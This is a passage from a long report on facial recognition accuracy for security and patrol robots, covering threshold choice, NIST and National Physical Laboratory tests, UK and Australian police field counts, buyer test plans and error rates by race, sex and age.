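But Amazon's advice kept changing. The ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test* reports that Amazon recommended a 95% threshold for police on 26 July and 99% the next day. A year earlier, Amazon and a sheriff's office in Oregon had published instructions for searching arrest photographs at 85%. The ACLU also found that a page on Amazon's website showed 80% for "Face-Based User Verification", which is hard to reconcile with Amazon's remark about hot dogs.

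It emerged in 2019 that the Oregon office used no minimum score and saw the five closest faces however low they scored. *About-Face*, a timeline by the Project On Government Oversight, reports that an Amazon manager defended this by saying that people reviewed every lead, and that the company then went back to recommending a 99% minimum. The defence has some merit for detective work, but it contradicts Amazon's own rule.

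Amazon was right that the ACLU's threshold was too low for the task, but the ACLU had good reason to test it, because a careless customer would use the same setting. Even a low FMR produced false matches, because searching 25,000 arrest photographs for 535 members of Congress takes about 13.4 million comparisons. If each of the 28 misidentified members matched one photograph, the FMR was about 1 in 480,000. With a gallery of 400 employees and pictures as good as official portraits, the same FMR would let through only about one stranger in 1,200. The 80% threshold might therefore have been strict enough for a small office.

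Even after the dispute, AWS's *SearchFacesByImage*, the current instructions for programmers, still gives a default of 80%. AWS's *FaceSearchSettings* gives the same default for streaming video, which is closer to what a robot sends, and the service raises any lower value to 80%. However, AWS's *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence* recommends 99% for public safety and gives the same figure for checking a face together with an employee's badge. A robot developer who used the service without choosing a threshold would get a setting that Amazon considers unsuitable for security work. Since the dispute, Amazon has barred police from using the face matching service in criminal investigations.

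### Choosing a threshold for each gallery

The office and the stadium need different thresholds. The office's looser setting, with an FMR of 1 in 10,000, would produce about 2,400 false alerts in the stadium. The stadium's stricter setting misses 30% of people, and if it missed the same share of employees, the office guards would make 60 needless challenges a night. The office can tolerate a fairly high FMR because few strangers come in, but it needs a low miss rate because the robot meets staff constantly. The stadium needs a low FMR, even if that means missing more people.

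A site with both a staff gallery and a watch list should therefore run two searches for each face, with a separate threshold for each search. It can choose the thresholds as follows, where the targets are again assumptions.

1. Decide how many false positives are tolerable. For a watch list, this depends on the guards' time. Grother and colleagues give the example of a passport office that receives 10,000 applications a day and can review ten cases an hour, and so sets its FPIR at 2.4%. If the stadium's guards can check ten false alerts during a match, its FPIR must be 0.02%. For a staff gallery, the limit is the share of strangers who may pass as employees, say 1%.
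2. Divide by the size of the gallery to get the FMR. The stadium needs 1 in 2.5 million, and the office 1 in 40,000.
3. Find the threshold that gives this FMR with pictures from the robot's own camera. AWS advises customers to collect typical pairs of pictures, label each pair as the same person or different people, and try thresholds until the results are satisfactory. Five patrol pictures of each of the 400 employees, compared with everybody else's templates, give 798,000 comparisons between different people. At 1 in 40,000 the office would expect about 20 false matches, enough for a rough estimate.
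4. Measure the misses at that threshold. The office can use the same pictures, counting the misses for each employee. The stadium can use volunteers on a test list, as the railway police do. The College of Policing warns against pushing the hit rate as high as possible, because the false alerts may become unmanageable.
5. If the system misses too many people, take better pictures before lowering the threshold. A shorter watch list also helps. Removing half the names roughly halves the false alerts, which leaves room for a lower threshold that finds more of the people who remain.

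The third step is harder for the stadium. At a false match rate of 1 in 2.5 million, the office's 798,000 comparisons would probably produce no false matches, so the stadium couldn't use them to tell a good threshold from one several times too loose. It needs a much larger collection of faces filmed in similar conditions, and in practice that means asking the supplier or an independent laboratory for results.

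Software that adjusts its scores to the gallery needs a different test. The office can remove one employee's template, search for that employee among the other 399, and repeat this for everybody. Each employee stands in for a stranger, so the share of searches that return a name directly estimates the FPIR. The estimate may be a little too high if some employees are related.

A threshold chosen for one product doesn't carry over to another. Essex Police announced that they would set theirs at "0.6 or above" to keep false positives even between groups. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that campaigners pointed out that this figure came from the NPL's test of NEC software, while the force used Corsight's. The NPL has since tested Corsight's product at a range of thresholds with lists of 1,800, 18,000 and 180,000 people, and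 Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026) calls the results an important basis for choosing the setting. A robot's owner should repeat the measurements after a software upgrade or a change of camera, and redo the division in the second step whenever the gallery grows substantially.

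## Testing accuracy in the laboratory and in the field

The office and stadium calculations used assumed error rates. Measured rates come from three kinds of test. A laboratory can run the software on stored photographs of people whose identities it knows, or film volunteers walking through a staged setting. The operator of a working system can also count its alerts and check how many were wrong.

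Facial recognition software can do very well in one kind of test and badly in another. Tests on stored photographs allow millions of searches and give every developer the same task, but they leave out the robot's camera, the lighting and the patrol. Staged tests can include all three, though usually with a few hundred volunteers at most. Counts from real use can cover millions of passers-by, but the operator doesn't know who most of them are.

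### Stored photographs

NIST runs the best-known tests of this kind. Developers submit finished software, and NIST tests it on pictures that it does not release. To compare products, NIST sets the threshold to give a chosen FPIR and then measures the FNIR, so no developer can get a low miss rate by accepting many false positives.

The largest gallery that NIST (2021) describes holds one mugshot of each of 12 million people. In February 2023, Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported that software from the French company Idemia had matched 99.88% of faces in this test, missing about one in 830. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a miss rate of 0.15%, at a fixed false positive rate, for software from the Japanese company NEC. If a site with 500 employees could get pictures this good, missed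 matches would rarely be a problem.

NIST then closed its face tests until September 2025 to update its computers and introduce new sets of pictures, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* (2025). New results, again including a gallery of 12 million, were out by August 2026, when IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced, without giving miss rates, that it had come first in most categories. A first place is of little use to a buyer, because the winner may be ahead by a hundredth of a percentage point. Buyers should check the gallery size, FPIR and FNIR in NIST's own tables for the kind of picture most like the robot's.

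NIST tests facial recognition on several kinds of picture. In 2021 it added photographs from airport immigration lanes and from kiosks for registered travellers. It searched both sets against the same gallery of near-standard portraits, so any difference in misses between them comes from the photographs being searched. A traveller at a kiosk may look at the screen instead of the lens, or stand too close. The leading company also differed by kind of picture in the 2023 results, with Idemia first on police portraits and the Chinese company CloudWalk first on both immigration-lane and kiosk photographs.

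Errors rise much further when people don't pose at all. In NIST's airport concourse videos, the best miss rate was 5%, about 40 times Idemia's rate on police portraits, even though the gallery was 250 times smaller. At the boarding gate, where people filed past a single webcam, the best rate rounded to zero with a gallery the same size as the concourse's. A robot that meets people at a doorway may therefore do far better than the same robot in a car park, since video itself isn't the problem.

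The low miss rates in those video tests came with false positives, whose frequency can be estimated from slides by Hom and colleagues. In the sports arena, where the best algorithm missed only 3% of people, NIST allowed 200 false positives in 7,995 minutes of footage. If they were spread over all the footage, there was one every 40 minutes, or 12 in an eight-hour shift from one camera. The concourse test allowed 10 in 2,883 minutes, or about one every five hours, with a gallery 100 times as large. Miss rates alone would make the arena look like the easier setting.

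### Volunteers in a staged setting

NIST's video tests used small numbers of actors: 50 each in the concourse and the arena, 80 in the public space, 250 at the boarding gate and 375 in the luggage area. The two days of concourse footage show the same 50 faces repeatedly, so two actors with poor gallery pictures could alone account for most of a 5% miss rate.

The measured error rate also depends on how the tester counts. Suppose a woman named Marcia is in the gallery and walks through a scene for 20 seconds. The tracking software loses her twice, so it treats her as three people and runs three searches. The first two return nothing above the threshold and the third finds her. NIST counts this as a success, because it measures only whether the software recognised her at some point.

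That rule suits a watch list, where one alert is enough, but it is too generous for a robot that checks staff and reports everyone it can't match. If Marcia works at the site, the first two searches could each send a guard to question her, even though her official miss rate is zero. A buyer should ask how many needless challenges result each time an employee walks past the robot, or test a version that waits for several failed searches before raising an alert.

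To measure false positives, Hom and colleagues ran the videos against a separate gallery that contained none of the people in them, so any match was wrong. They counted each person at most once per video, however many false matches that person produced. Calculating a false positive rate this way requires knowing how many people walked through the scene. NIST did not know this in its 2015 test, so it could not turn its count of false positives into a rate.

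A test on recorded video gives the software the same frames whatever it does, so it doesn't show whether a robot would have turned its zoom camera to the right person, stopped in time or kept its lens clean. NIST's 2024 test also left out the detection of evasion. A fuller staged test puts volunteers in front of the actual cameras, as Mansfield did for the National Physical Laboratory.

### Police counts from the street

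The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, publish the largest detailed counts from field use covered in this report. Their annual report for September 2024 to September 2025 lists 3,147,436 faces seen, 2,077 alerts and 10 false alerts. The cameras were on police vans, with officers nearby.

The 10 false alerts work out to one per 315,000 faces (0.0003%) or one per 208 alerts (0.48%). The Metropolitan Police chose the per-face figure for its press release, *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025).

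Both rates are correct, but they measure different things. The per-face rate is the chance that a person who walks past the camera once is falsely flagged. It is almost the same as the FPIR, because hardly anyone on a London street is on the list. The per-alert rate is the chance that an alert is wrong, which an officer needs to know before stopping somebody. As in the stadium example, this rate depends heavily on how many listed people walk by.

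British Transport Police put facial recognition cameras running NEC's NeoFace M40 software on London station concourses for six months from 11 February 2026, in a pilot that cost about £320,000. By June the cameras had scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) gives later figures of more than 500,000 faces scanned, still with one false match, and no arrests that came directly from the technology.

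Per face, the rail cameras did slightly better than the London vans. Per alert, they were wrong every time.

| Police system | Faces seen | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, September 2024 to September 2025 | 3,147,436 | 2,077 | 10 | 1 in 315,000 | 0.48% |
| London, 6 January to 16 October 2026 | about 4.65 million | 2,878 | 17 | 1 in 274,000 | 0.59% |
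| British Transport Police, six-month pilot, 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | about 1 in 500,000 | 100% |
| Western Australia, five-month trial, 2026 | 1,380,882 | not given | 9 | 1 in 153,000 | not given |

The 2026 London figures are totals for the 295 deployments in the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). The force estimated the numbers of faces. Most of the watch lists held between 17,000 and 19,000 people, and the threshold was 0.64 throughout.

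The Australian figures come from Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. Police there quoted an error rate of 0.00065%, which is nine false alerts divided by all 1.38 million faces scanned. Civil Liberties Australia disputed that calculation. The police also said the alerts led to 122 arrests, contact with 146 registered sex offenders and 10 welfare checks. If those are all separate people and there were no other correct alerts, about 3% of the alerts were false, which is several times the London rate.

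In London, the share of false alerts fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, according to South East Londoner. The 2020 figure may be based on very few alerts, since seven false alerts out of eight would be enough to produce it.

Even the recent counts of false alerts are small. The force's announcement *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* gives 12 for "last year", again among more than three million faces. Moving the start of the year by a few months seems to have raised the rate by about a fifth. With 10 false alerts, chance alone could easily produce a rate between about 1 in 190,000 and 1 in 580,000. BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the ten people falsely flagged were Black, so error rates by race need a separate analysis.

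The counts also depend on someone confirming whether each alert was right. The 2026 London record lists about 50 alerts that the police consider true but have not confirmed. Officers may have lost the person in the crowd, or compared the pictures without checking an identity document. If all of these alerts were wrong, which is unlikely, the share of false alerts would be 2.3%, four times the published 0.59%. A few rows also don't add up. For 29 September in Bromley, for example, the record lists seven alerts and four arrests, but no true or false alerts.

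### The people nobody noticed

A count of alerts doesn't include listed people who walked past without triggering one. London recorded 2,067 correct alerts in the year to September 2025. The software would have missed about 255 listed people if it detected 89% of those who passed, or 2,067 if it detected half. The number of false alerts would be the same in either case.

This makes the rail result hard to interpret. At London's rates, 500,000 faces should have produced one or two false alerts and about 330 correct ones. The rail cameras produced one false alert and no correct ones. Perhaps nobody on the list used those stations at those hours, or perhaps the cameras missed those who did because commuters hurry past with their heads down.

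Fraser Sampson, an expert on biometrics and surveillance cameras, says the number of alerts can depend on the place, the time of day, who is on the list and how likely particular people are to turn up. He is quoted in Российская газета's *В Лондоне провалом завершились испытания системы распознавания лиц на вокзалах* (2026), a Russian newspaper report based on the Guardian. London's street figures suggest that these factors matter a great deal. In Deptford on 27 July 2026, the system produced seven alerts from 2,871 faces, or one in 410. In Leicester Square ten days later, it produced one from 28,189, with the same threshold and a list of nearly the same size. Tourists are less likely than locals to be on a London police list, and dense crowds hide faces, but the counts don't show how much each effect contributed to the difference.

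Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) contains a smaller example. Two days in the town of Sale in October 2025 produced no alerts from 10,814 faces. A week later, two days in Bolton produced eight alerts from 20,257 faces, using a watchlist of about the same length. At Bolton's rate, Sale would have had about four alerts. The lack of alerts in Sale could mean that nobody on the list passed the camera or that the camera was badly placed.

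Testing with seeded volunteers, who are added to the list and walk past the camera at recorded times, can settle the matter. If 50 volunteers each pass four times and the system raises alerts on 178 of the 200 passes, it has found 89% and missed 11%. At the stations, such a test would show whether the cameras could recognise anybody at all, and publishing its result alongside the zero would be more useful than scanning another half a million faces.

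Testing with volunteers probably makes a system look more accurate than it is. Volunteers have recent photographs, know where the camera is and have no reason to avoid it. A wanted man may be wearing a cap, and the picture of him on file may be a ten-year-old custody photograph. The test is more realistic if the volunteers supply old photographs and follow instructions such as "look at your phone" or "walk behind somebody taller". Even then, the measured miss rate is better treated as a minimum.

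When a robot checks staff, the site can measure misses on ordinary nights without volunteers, because nearly everyone the robot meets is in the gallery and a badge reader at the door already records who is in the building. False matches are harder to measure because few strangers come in. A robot that checks a watch list meets plenty of strangers but hardly any listed people, so its misses are harder to measure than its false matches.

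### From a police van to a patrol robot

No independent test of face matching on a patrol robot has been found. Dubai's transport authority said it was studying the errors of its beach robot, but no results have been found either. For now, any accuracy figures quoted for such robots come from the maker's own tests or from a different kind of system.

London's police system gives one false alert per 274,000 faces checked against about 18,000 names, or roughly one false match in 5 billion comparisons. If another system performed as well, and false alerts fell in proportion to the length of the list, a stadium with 500 names and 50,000 visitors would get one false alert about every 200 events. The earlier stadium calculation assumed 25 per event.

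A robot is unlikely to come close to that without similar pictures. Police set up still cameras where people walk towards them, and they can move the van if the spot doesn't work. The first five deployments listed in the Manchester force's register all took place between 9:25 in the morning and 3 in the afternoon. A patrol robot moves, often works at night, and films people from the side and from behind.

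It isn't clear whether misses or false matches would increase more. At a strict threshold, bad pictures mostly cause misses, so a robot could have a false alert rate as low as the police's while recognising almost nobody. But Rite Aid's experience suggests that a blurred picture in the gallery can also match hundreds of strangers.

Having officers nearby also affects how many errors are found. *Police use of facial recognition* tells the public to expect "lots of police officers about" when the cameras are on. An officer compares the picture with the person a few seconds after the alert, so the force usually learns whether the match was right. If a robot raises an alert in an empty car park, a guard may take five minutes to arrive. If the person has left by then, the site would never learn whether the alert was false. A robot could appear more accurate than a police van simply because nobody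 checked most of its alerts.

The nearest police equivalent is a pilot in Croydon, in south London, which ran from October 2025 to March 2026. The Metropolitan Police fixed cameras to lampposts and other street furniture and monitored them remotely. Over 470,000 people walked past in 24 operations, with one false alert, according to its *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* notes that the figure comes from a press release, issued while police and government were trying to build support for wider use. The pilot is still decent evidence that the operator doesn't have to sit beside the camera, but the force switched the cameras on only when officers were there, so it doesn't show that a site can do without people on the ground.

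### A test plan for a buyer

An organisation considering a robot can run its own test in a few weeks. It should write down the pass marks first, such as "at most 5% of staff encounters end in a needless challenge", and keep the software version and threshold fixed until the test is over. The supplier can help set up the robot but shouldn't decide which results count.

The robot should be tested on its real patrol route at its normal speed. A demonstration in which it parks in front of people in a lobby mostly shows how well it works there. It helps to record results separately for four or five places, such as the entrance, a corridor, the loading bay and the far end of the car park. If the robot works well only at the entrance, a fixed camera there may be a better purchase.

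The test should cover the lighting conditions in which the robot will work, including the worst. For an outdoor site, that means at least daylight, low sun, and night with the usual lamps on. If the purchase can wait, it is also worth testing in rain and when people are wearing winter clothing.

About 100 volunteers should each walk past the robot twice in each lighting condition, wearing their normal clothes and glasses. Some should walk in groups or look at their phones. The gallery should hold the photographs the site would use: badge photos of staff, some of them years old, and, for a watch list, stills from the shop's cameras of the sort a guard would upload after an incident.

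Testers must record who passed the robot and when without relying on the robot itself, for example with a badge reader or a clipboard. If the robot's log is the only record, a face it never detected will be left out of the results instead of counting as a miss.

Adding volunteers improves a test more than adding passes per volunteer. If the robot misses 10% of 200 independent passes, the true miss rate probably lies within about 4 percentage points of that. But misses cluster on the same people. This clustering is measured by the correlation between results for the same person, which runs from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten passes each by 20 people give about as much information as 36 independent passes, and the margin grows to about 10 points. Two passes each by 100 people give about as much as 133, with a margin of about 5 points.

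The number of strangers who must pass the robot in a test depends on how rare a false match has to be. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no false matches in *n* independent passages is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of about 3/*n*. So if 30,000 strangers pass without a false alert, the operator can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. With one false alert the limit rises to 4.7/*n*, and with two it rises to 6.3/*n*.

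| Different strangers tested | Limit with no false match | Limit with one | Limit with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 63 | 1 in 48 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 630 | 1 in 480 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 6,300 | 1 in 4,800 |

The strangers in the test have to be different people. If 300 strangers walk past 100 times each, there are 30,000 passages, but the evidence about how many strangers resemble somebody in the gallery still comes from 300 faces. That evidence supports a limit closer to 1 in 100 than to 1 in 10,000.

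The stadium could tolerate a false alert for one visitor in 5,000, so its test needs at least 15,000 visitors with no false alerts. One match day could supply them. The office was willing to let 1% of strangers pass as employees, so its test needs only 300 strangers, none of whom pass, but at two unfamiliar visitors a day that would take five months.

The office can check the 1% target sooner by using a separate gallery, as NIST does. It loads the templates of 400 people who have agreed to take part and cannot be in the building, such as employees of a branch in another country, and lets the robot patrol as usual. Any match is then false. If none of the site's own 400 employees matches anybody, the limit is 3/400, or 0.75%, which meets the target. The test gallery should be as large as the real one and have a similar mix of ages, sexes and ethnic backgrounds, because false matches are more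 common between people who share these traits.

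## Error rates by race, sex and age

Facial recognition software makes more mistakes about some groups of people than about others, which researchers call a demographic differential. In *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, slides updated in December 2025, NIST prefers that term to "bias", which has several other meanings in statistics and engineering. The figures below are for software run on stored photographs or police cameras, not on patrol robots.

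### NIST's results

NIST uses different photographs to test the two kinds of error in one-to-one verification, according to its *FRTE Demographics* page. It measures missed matches by comparing medium-quality airport immigration photos with good portraits of the same people. It measures false matches by comparing good frontal portraits of two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall false match rate (FMR) of about 1 in 33,000, then calculates the rate for each group.

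False match rates vary widely by race, sex and age, though missed match rates vary little. The Federation of American Scientists averaged NIST's March 2025 results for the ten best algorithms and found that false matches were about 23 times as common among West Africans as among Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times as common among women as among men, and 2.9 times as common among people over 65 as among people aged 20 to 35. These differences can compound. With the top algorithm, the false match rate was about 1 in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about 1 in 50 for West African women over 65.

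The Federation's account of the test matches NIST's page, except that it has "West Africa" where NIST's column heading is "E. Africa". The discrepancy makes little difference to the conclusion, because NIST's slides show high rates in both regions. For one algorithm, the slides list an FMR of 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65.

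NIST separately tests searches of a gallery. It searched 858,098 visa-style photographs against 727,975 border photographs of people born in Eastern Europe, West Africa, South Asia or East Asia. It set the threshold so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women who were not in the gallery returned a false match. In the worst case that NIST highlights, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times that baseline, or 40%. The rate it highlights for West African women was 19 times the baseline. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times the baseline.

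Part of the 200-fold difference arises because the gallery held 94,115 East Asian women but only 27,994 Eastern European women, which gave an East Asian woman over three times as many chances to match someone from her own group. Adjusting for this reduces the ratio to about 60. The same adjustment raises the ratio for West African women from 19 to about 50, because the gallery held only 10,675 of them.

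NIST uses an invented example to show how a minority in the gallery can still get most of the false matches. The gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women, 1 in 10 million between men, and zero between a woman and a man. About 20% of women who are not in the gallery would then falsely match someone in it, compared with 0.8% of men.

The same can happen in a small office. Suppose a staff gallery has 400 employees, of whom 380 are Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and 20 are West African women over 65. At the top algorithm's error rates, and assuming independent comparisons, a male stranger who matches the men in age and origin has a 2.5% chance of passing as an employee, while a female stranger who matches the women in age and origin has a 33% chance.

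### How far to trust the ratios

The 358-fold difference that the Federation calculates between the top algorithm's two extreme groups is much less reliable than the 23-fold average. Narrow groups such as West African women over 65 contain fewer photographs, so their error rates are less certain, and dividing one uncertain rate by another adds to the uncertainty.

Wrong names in the data can also inflate the false match rate. If two photographs of one woman carry different names, a correct match between them counts as false. The Federation notes that such mistakes may be more common in some countries than in others. They could matter a lot where the true rate is 1 in 15,000, but they can hardly explain a rate of 1 in 50, because one in every 50 pairs would have to show the same person.

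NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in for race because most of its photographs have no record of race. It chose countries with little recent migration from other continents to make the stand-in more reliable. The groups are still broad, and "South Asia" includes both Afghanistan and Myanmar. They also don't match the groups a British or American site would record, since a Black Londoner may have Caribbean, Nigerian or mixed ancestry. Photographs from different countries may also differ in camera and lighting.

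Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a leading face recognition company, told the Federation that in practice the company finds a differential of about 1.5 between racial groups. This is far below NIST's averages, and the company has a commercial interest in a low number. The figure could still be right, since one algorithm in NIST's search test kept all its groups within a factor of three. It may also cover broader groups than NIST's, or come from different pictures and thresholds. The Federation gives no data to support it, so a buyer should ask the supplier for results by group instead of assuming 1.5.

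Critics also complain that NIST's photographs are too good to represent real use. NIST answers that false matches differ between groups even in good photographs. Poor photographs can widen or narrow the gap depending on the algorithm, in ways nobody fully understands. The Federation cites some evidence that the gap grows as the task gets harder, so it could be wider for robots than in NIST's tests.

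### British tests of police software

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) has tested several police systems on pictures of the same 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets. Mansfield's study of the NEC software that London's police use for live facial recognition (National Physical Laboratory, 2023) found no statistically significant differences by age, sex or ethnicity at the settings the police use, meaning that chance could plausibly have produced the differences. Only seven volunteers had false matches, so the test could have detected only a very large difference.

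*Facial Recognition Technologies* (National Physical Laboratory, 2025) tested the Cognitec software that British police use to search the Police National Database for suspects after a crime. These searches aren't live recognition, but the report shows unusually clearly how the threshold changes the gap in error rates between groups. The gallery held about 180,000 custody photographs, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people and of women and men. The pictures searched against it were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes.

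| Threshold | False positives (FPIR): white | Asian | Black | Misses (FNIR): white | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8.7% | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 0.85 | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 3.1% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| 0.80 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 0.75 | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 0.9% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 0.70 | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 0.3% | 0% | 0.2% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was about 140 times as high for Black people as for white people. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 cut the ratio to 4.4 but widened the gap from about 5 percentage points to 39. The ratio of 140 is unreliable because the FPIR of 0.04% for white volunteers represents about one false positive in roughly 1,600 searches. One more would have halved the ratio.

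At the strict threshold of 0.90, nobody had a false match, but the software missed 13.1% of Black people and only 2.1% of Asian people. An average for Black people hides a difference between men and women. At 0.90 the software missed Black men most often, at 17%, while at 0.80 Black women had an FPIR of 9.9%, against 0.4% for Black men.

Older people were falsely matched less often than younger ones in this test, contrary to NIST's findings. At 0.80, the FPIR was 0.1% for volunteers aged 42 and over but 5.2% for those aged 21 to 29. The likely reason is that three-quarters of the faces in the gallery were 40 or younger, so a volunteer of 60 had few people of a similar age to be mistaken for.

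The government published these results on 4 December 2025, with a consultation on a new legal framework for police facial recognition and a pledge to use the technology more. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police search the database about 25,000 times a month and find the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the gallery. The Home Office acknowledges that the software is more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". The summary doesn't give the threshold the police use, but in NPL's test the software reached a hit rate of 99% or more only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups were large.

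The Home Office replied that trained staff check every result, that it had bought a new algorithm, and that it had asked the police inspectorate to investigate. The data protection regulator, the ICO, had learned of the bias only the week before, which its deputy commissioner called disappointing in *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners said there was no evidence that the bias had harmed anyone in an individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design". Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* dates the tested version of the software to 2020 and notes that Cognitec has since updated it several times.

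The replacement did much better. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports no misses or false positives for any group at thresholds between 3,052 and 3,981 on Idemia's own scale. Error rates differed between groups outside that range. At a much stricter setting, the software missed 9.8% of Black women and 4.7% of Black men.

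Finding no errors among 401 people doesn't prove that the groups have equal error rates. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women. If none of 60 people matches anybody in the gallery, the true match rate could still be as high as about 5%. The pictures were also far sharper than a patrol robot's. Poor pictures lower the scores of true matches, so the range of thresholds that produce no errors could shrink or disappear.

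NPL calls a system "equitable" if there are no differences between groups, if the differences are not statistically significant, or if they are inconsequential for the people affected. The second criterion is easier to meet with fewer volunteers, because differences are less likely to be statistically significant in a small test. To judge what a pass means, a buyer needs to know how many people from each group took part.

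### A different kind of bias in Essex

Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports that NPL found no statistically significant differences between groups at thresholds of 55 and 63 in the Corsight software that Essex Police use. NPL also examined a threshold of 50, but the summary gives no result for it.

In a field test, University of Cambridge researchers had 188 people walk past Essex Police cameras in Chelmsford. *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, by Wilding and Booth, reports that the cameras recognised about half of those on the watch list and that Black people were "significantly more likely" to be identified than others. The force paused its deployments. By 20 March 2026 it was about to resume them after a software update and a change of policy, according to Big Brother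 Watch's *BBC* (2026).

In a statement quoted in Roch Valley Radio's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras*, the police described the problem as "potential bias in the positive identification rate". The software was better at finding listed Black people, so a wanted white man was more likely to walk past unnoticed than a wanted Black man. This is a different problem from false alerts about innocent people. If the software showed the same difference when identifying staff, guards would challenge Black employees less often than white employees.

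The developer may have trained the software too heavily on Black faces, a suggestion that the European Conservative's *Police Pause Facial Recognition After Higher Accuracy on Black Faces* attributes to the Guardian. If so, correcting one difference between groups may have created another. The case also shows why a buyer shouldn't rely on the supplier's evidence alone. Essex Police (2026) lists among its bias evidence US Department of Homeland Security results that the supplier provided during procurement, yet the difference still appeared on the street.

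### Eight out of ten in London

Eight of the ten people London's cameras falsely flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black. The Metropolitan Police said the sample was very small and any imbalances were "not statistically significant", according to the BBC. The quoted statement does not include the share of false alerts that would fall on Black people if the software treated everyone alike.

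Suppose that a false alert is equally likely to fall on anyone who walks past. If a share *p* of those people are Black, the chance that at least eight of ten false alerts fall on Black people is

45*p*⁸(1 − *p*)² + 10*p*⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*¹⁰

At *p* = 20% this is 0.008%, and at *p* = 40% it is 1.2%. Statisticians usually call a result significant if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time, so the London result is significant at both values. It would stop being significant only if about half of the people scanned were Black.

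The police choose where to put the cameras, so the make-up of London's population as a whole is the wrong baseline. London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026) puts the Black share of the population at 40% in Thornton Heath, 36% in Northumberland Park and 34% in Deptford, three sites used in 2024. Garbett is a Green politician who wants the cameras switched off and presumably picked striking examples. The figures also describe residents rather than passers-by. Even so, if 40% is near the top of the range, the make-up of the crowd alone probably doesn't explain eight out of ten.

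The makeup of the watch list could skew false alerts towards one group, even if the false match rate (FMR) is the same within each group. Most false matches pair two people from the same group, so the number for each group depends on how many of its members walk past and how many are on the list. Suppose that 40% of passers-by and 70% of listed people are Black, that the FMR is the same within each group, and that false matches never pair a Black person with someone who isn't Black. The ratio of false alerts for Black people to those for everyone else is then 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 to 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, so Black people get 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.18) = 61% of them. The chance that at least eight of ten false alerts involve Black people is 18%. If 60% of the list is Black, the share falls to 50% and the chance to 5.5%.

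The police may therefore be right that the result doesn't prove a fault in the algorithm. But being stopped by mistake does the same harm whether the list or the software caused the imbalance. The calculation also assumes that the ten alerts are independent. If one poor photograph on the list set off several of them, as happened on a larger scale at Rite Aid, the ten are weaker evidence than ten separate cases would be.

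Ten alerts are also too few to show that the software is unbiased. If 40% of passers-by were Black and their risk of a false alert were double everyone else's, eight or more of the ten people flagged would be Black only about one time in eight. A test on so few alerts would usually miss the doubling. Publishing the make-up of the watch lists and the ethnicity of the 17 people falsely flagged in 2026 would do more to settle the question than another statement about statistical significance.

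### Why the errors differ

Unbalanced training data is the best-known explanation. A network trained on few faces from a group learns less about how to tell that group's members apart. The strongest evidence is a 2011 study that the Federation describes, in which Western algorithms did better on white faces and East Asian algorithms did better on East Asian faces. The faces were the same and only the developers differed, so anatomy alone can't explain the result.

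Training a system on equal numbers of faces from each racial group doesn't guarantee equal error rates. One training set, BUPT-Balancedface, has equal numbers of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces, but researchers later found that the Asian and Indian faces consistently appeared larger in the pictures. In some experiments balanced data still gave unequal error rates, and in others less balanced data gave fairer results. Commercial developers rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of a product's difference in error rates between groups comes from it.

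Bad photography mainly causes missed matches. NIST's examples are cameras that underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and cameras that nobody adjusts for very tall or short people. Both matter for a patrol robot, which has a camera at a fixed height and often works in poor light. Matches can also be missed when longer hair covers more of the face or when a man shaves off an unusual beard. These causes are plausible, but NPL's result for Black men at the strictest threshold isn't enough to tell which of them, if any, was responsible.

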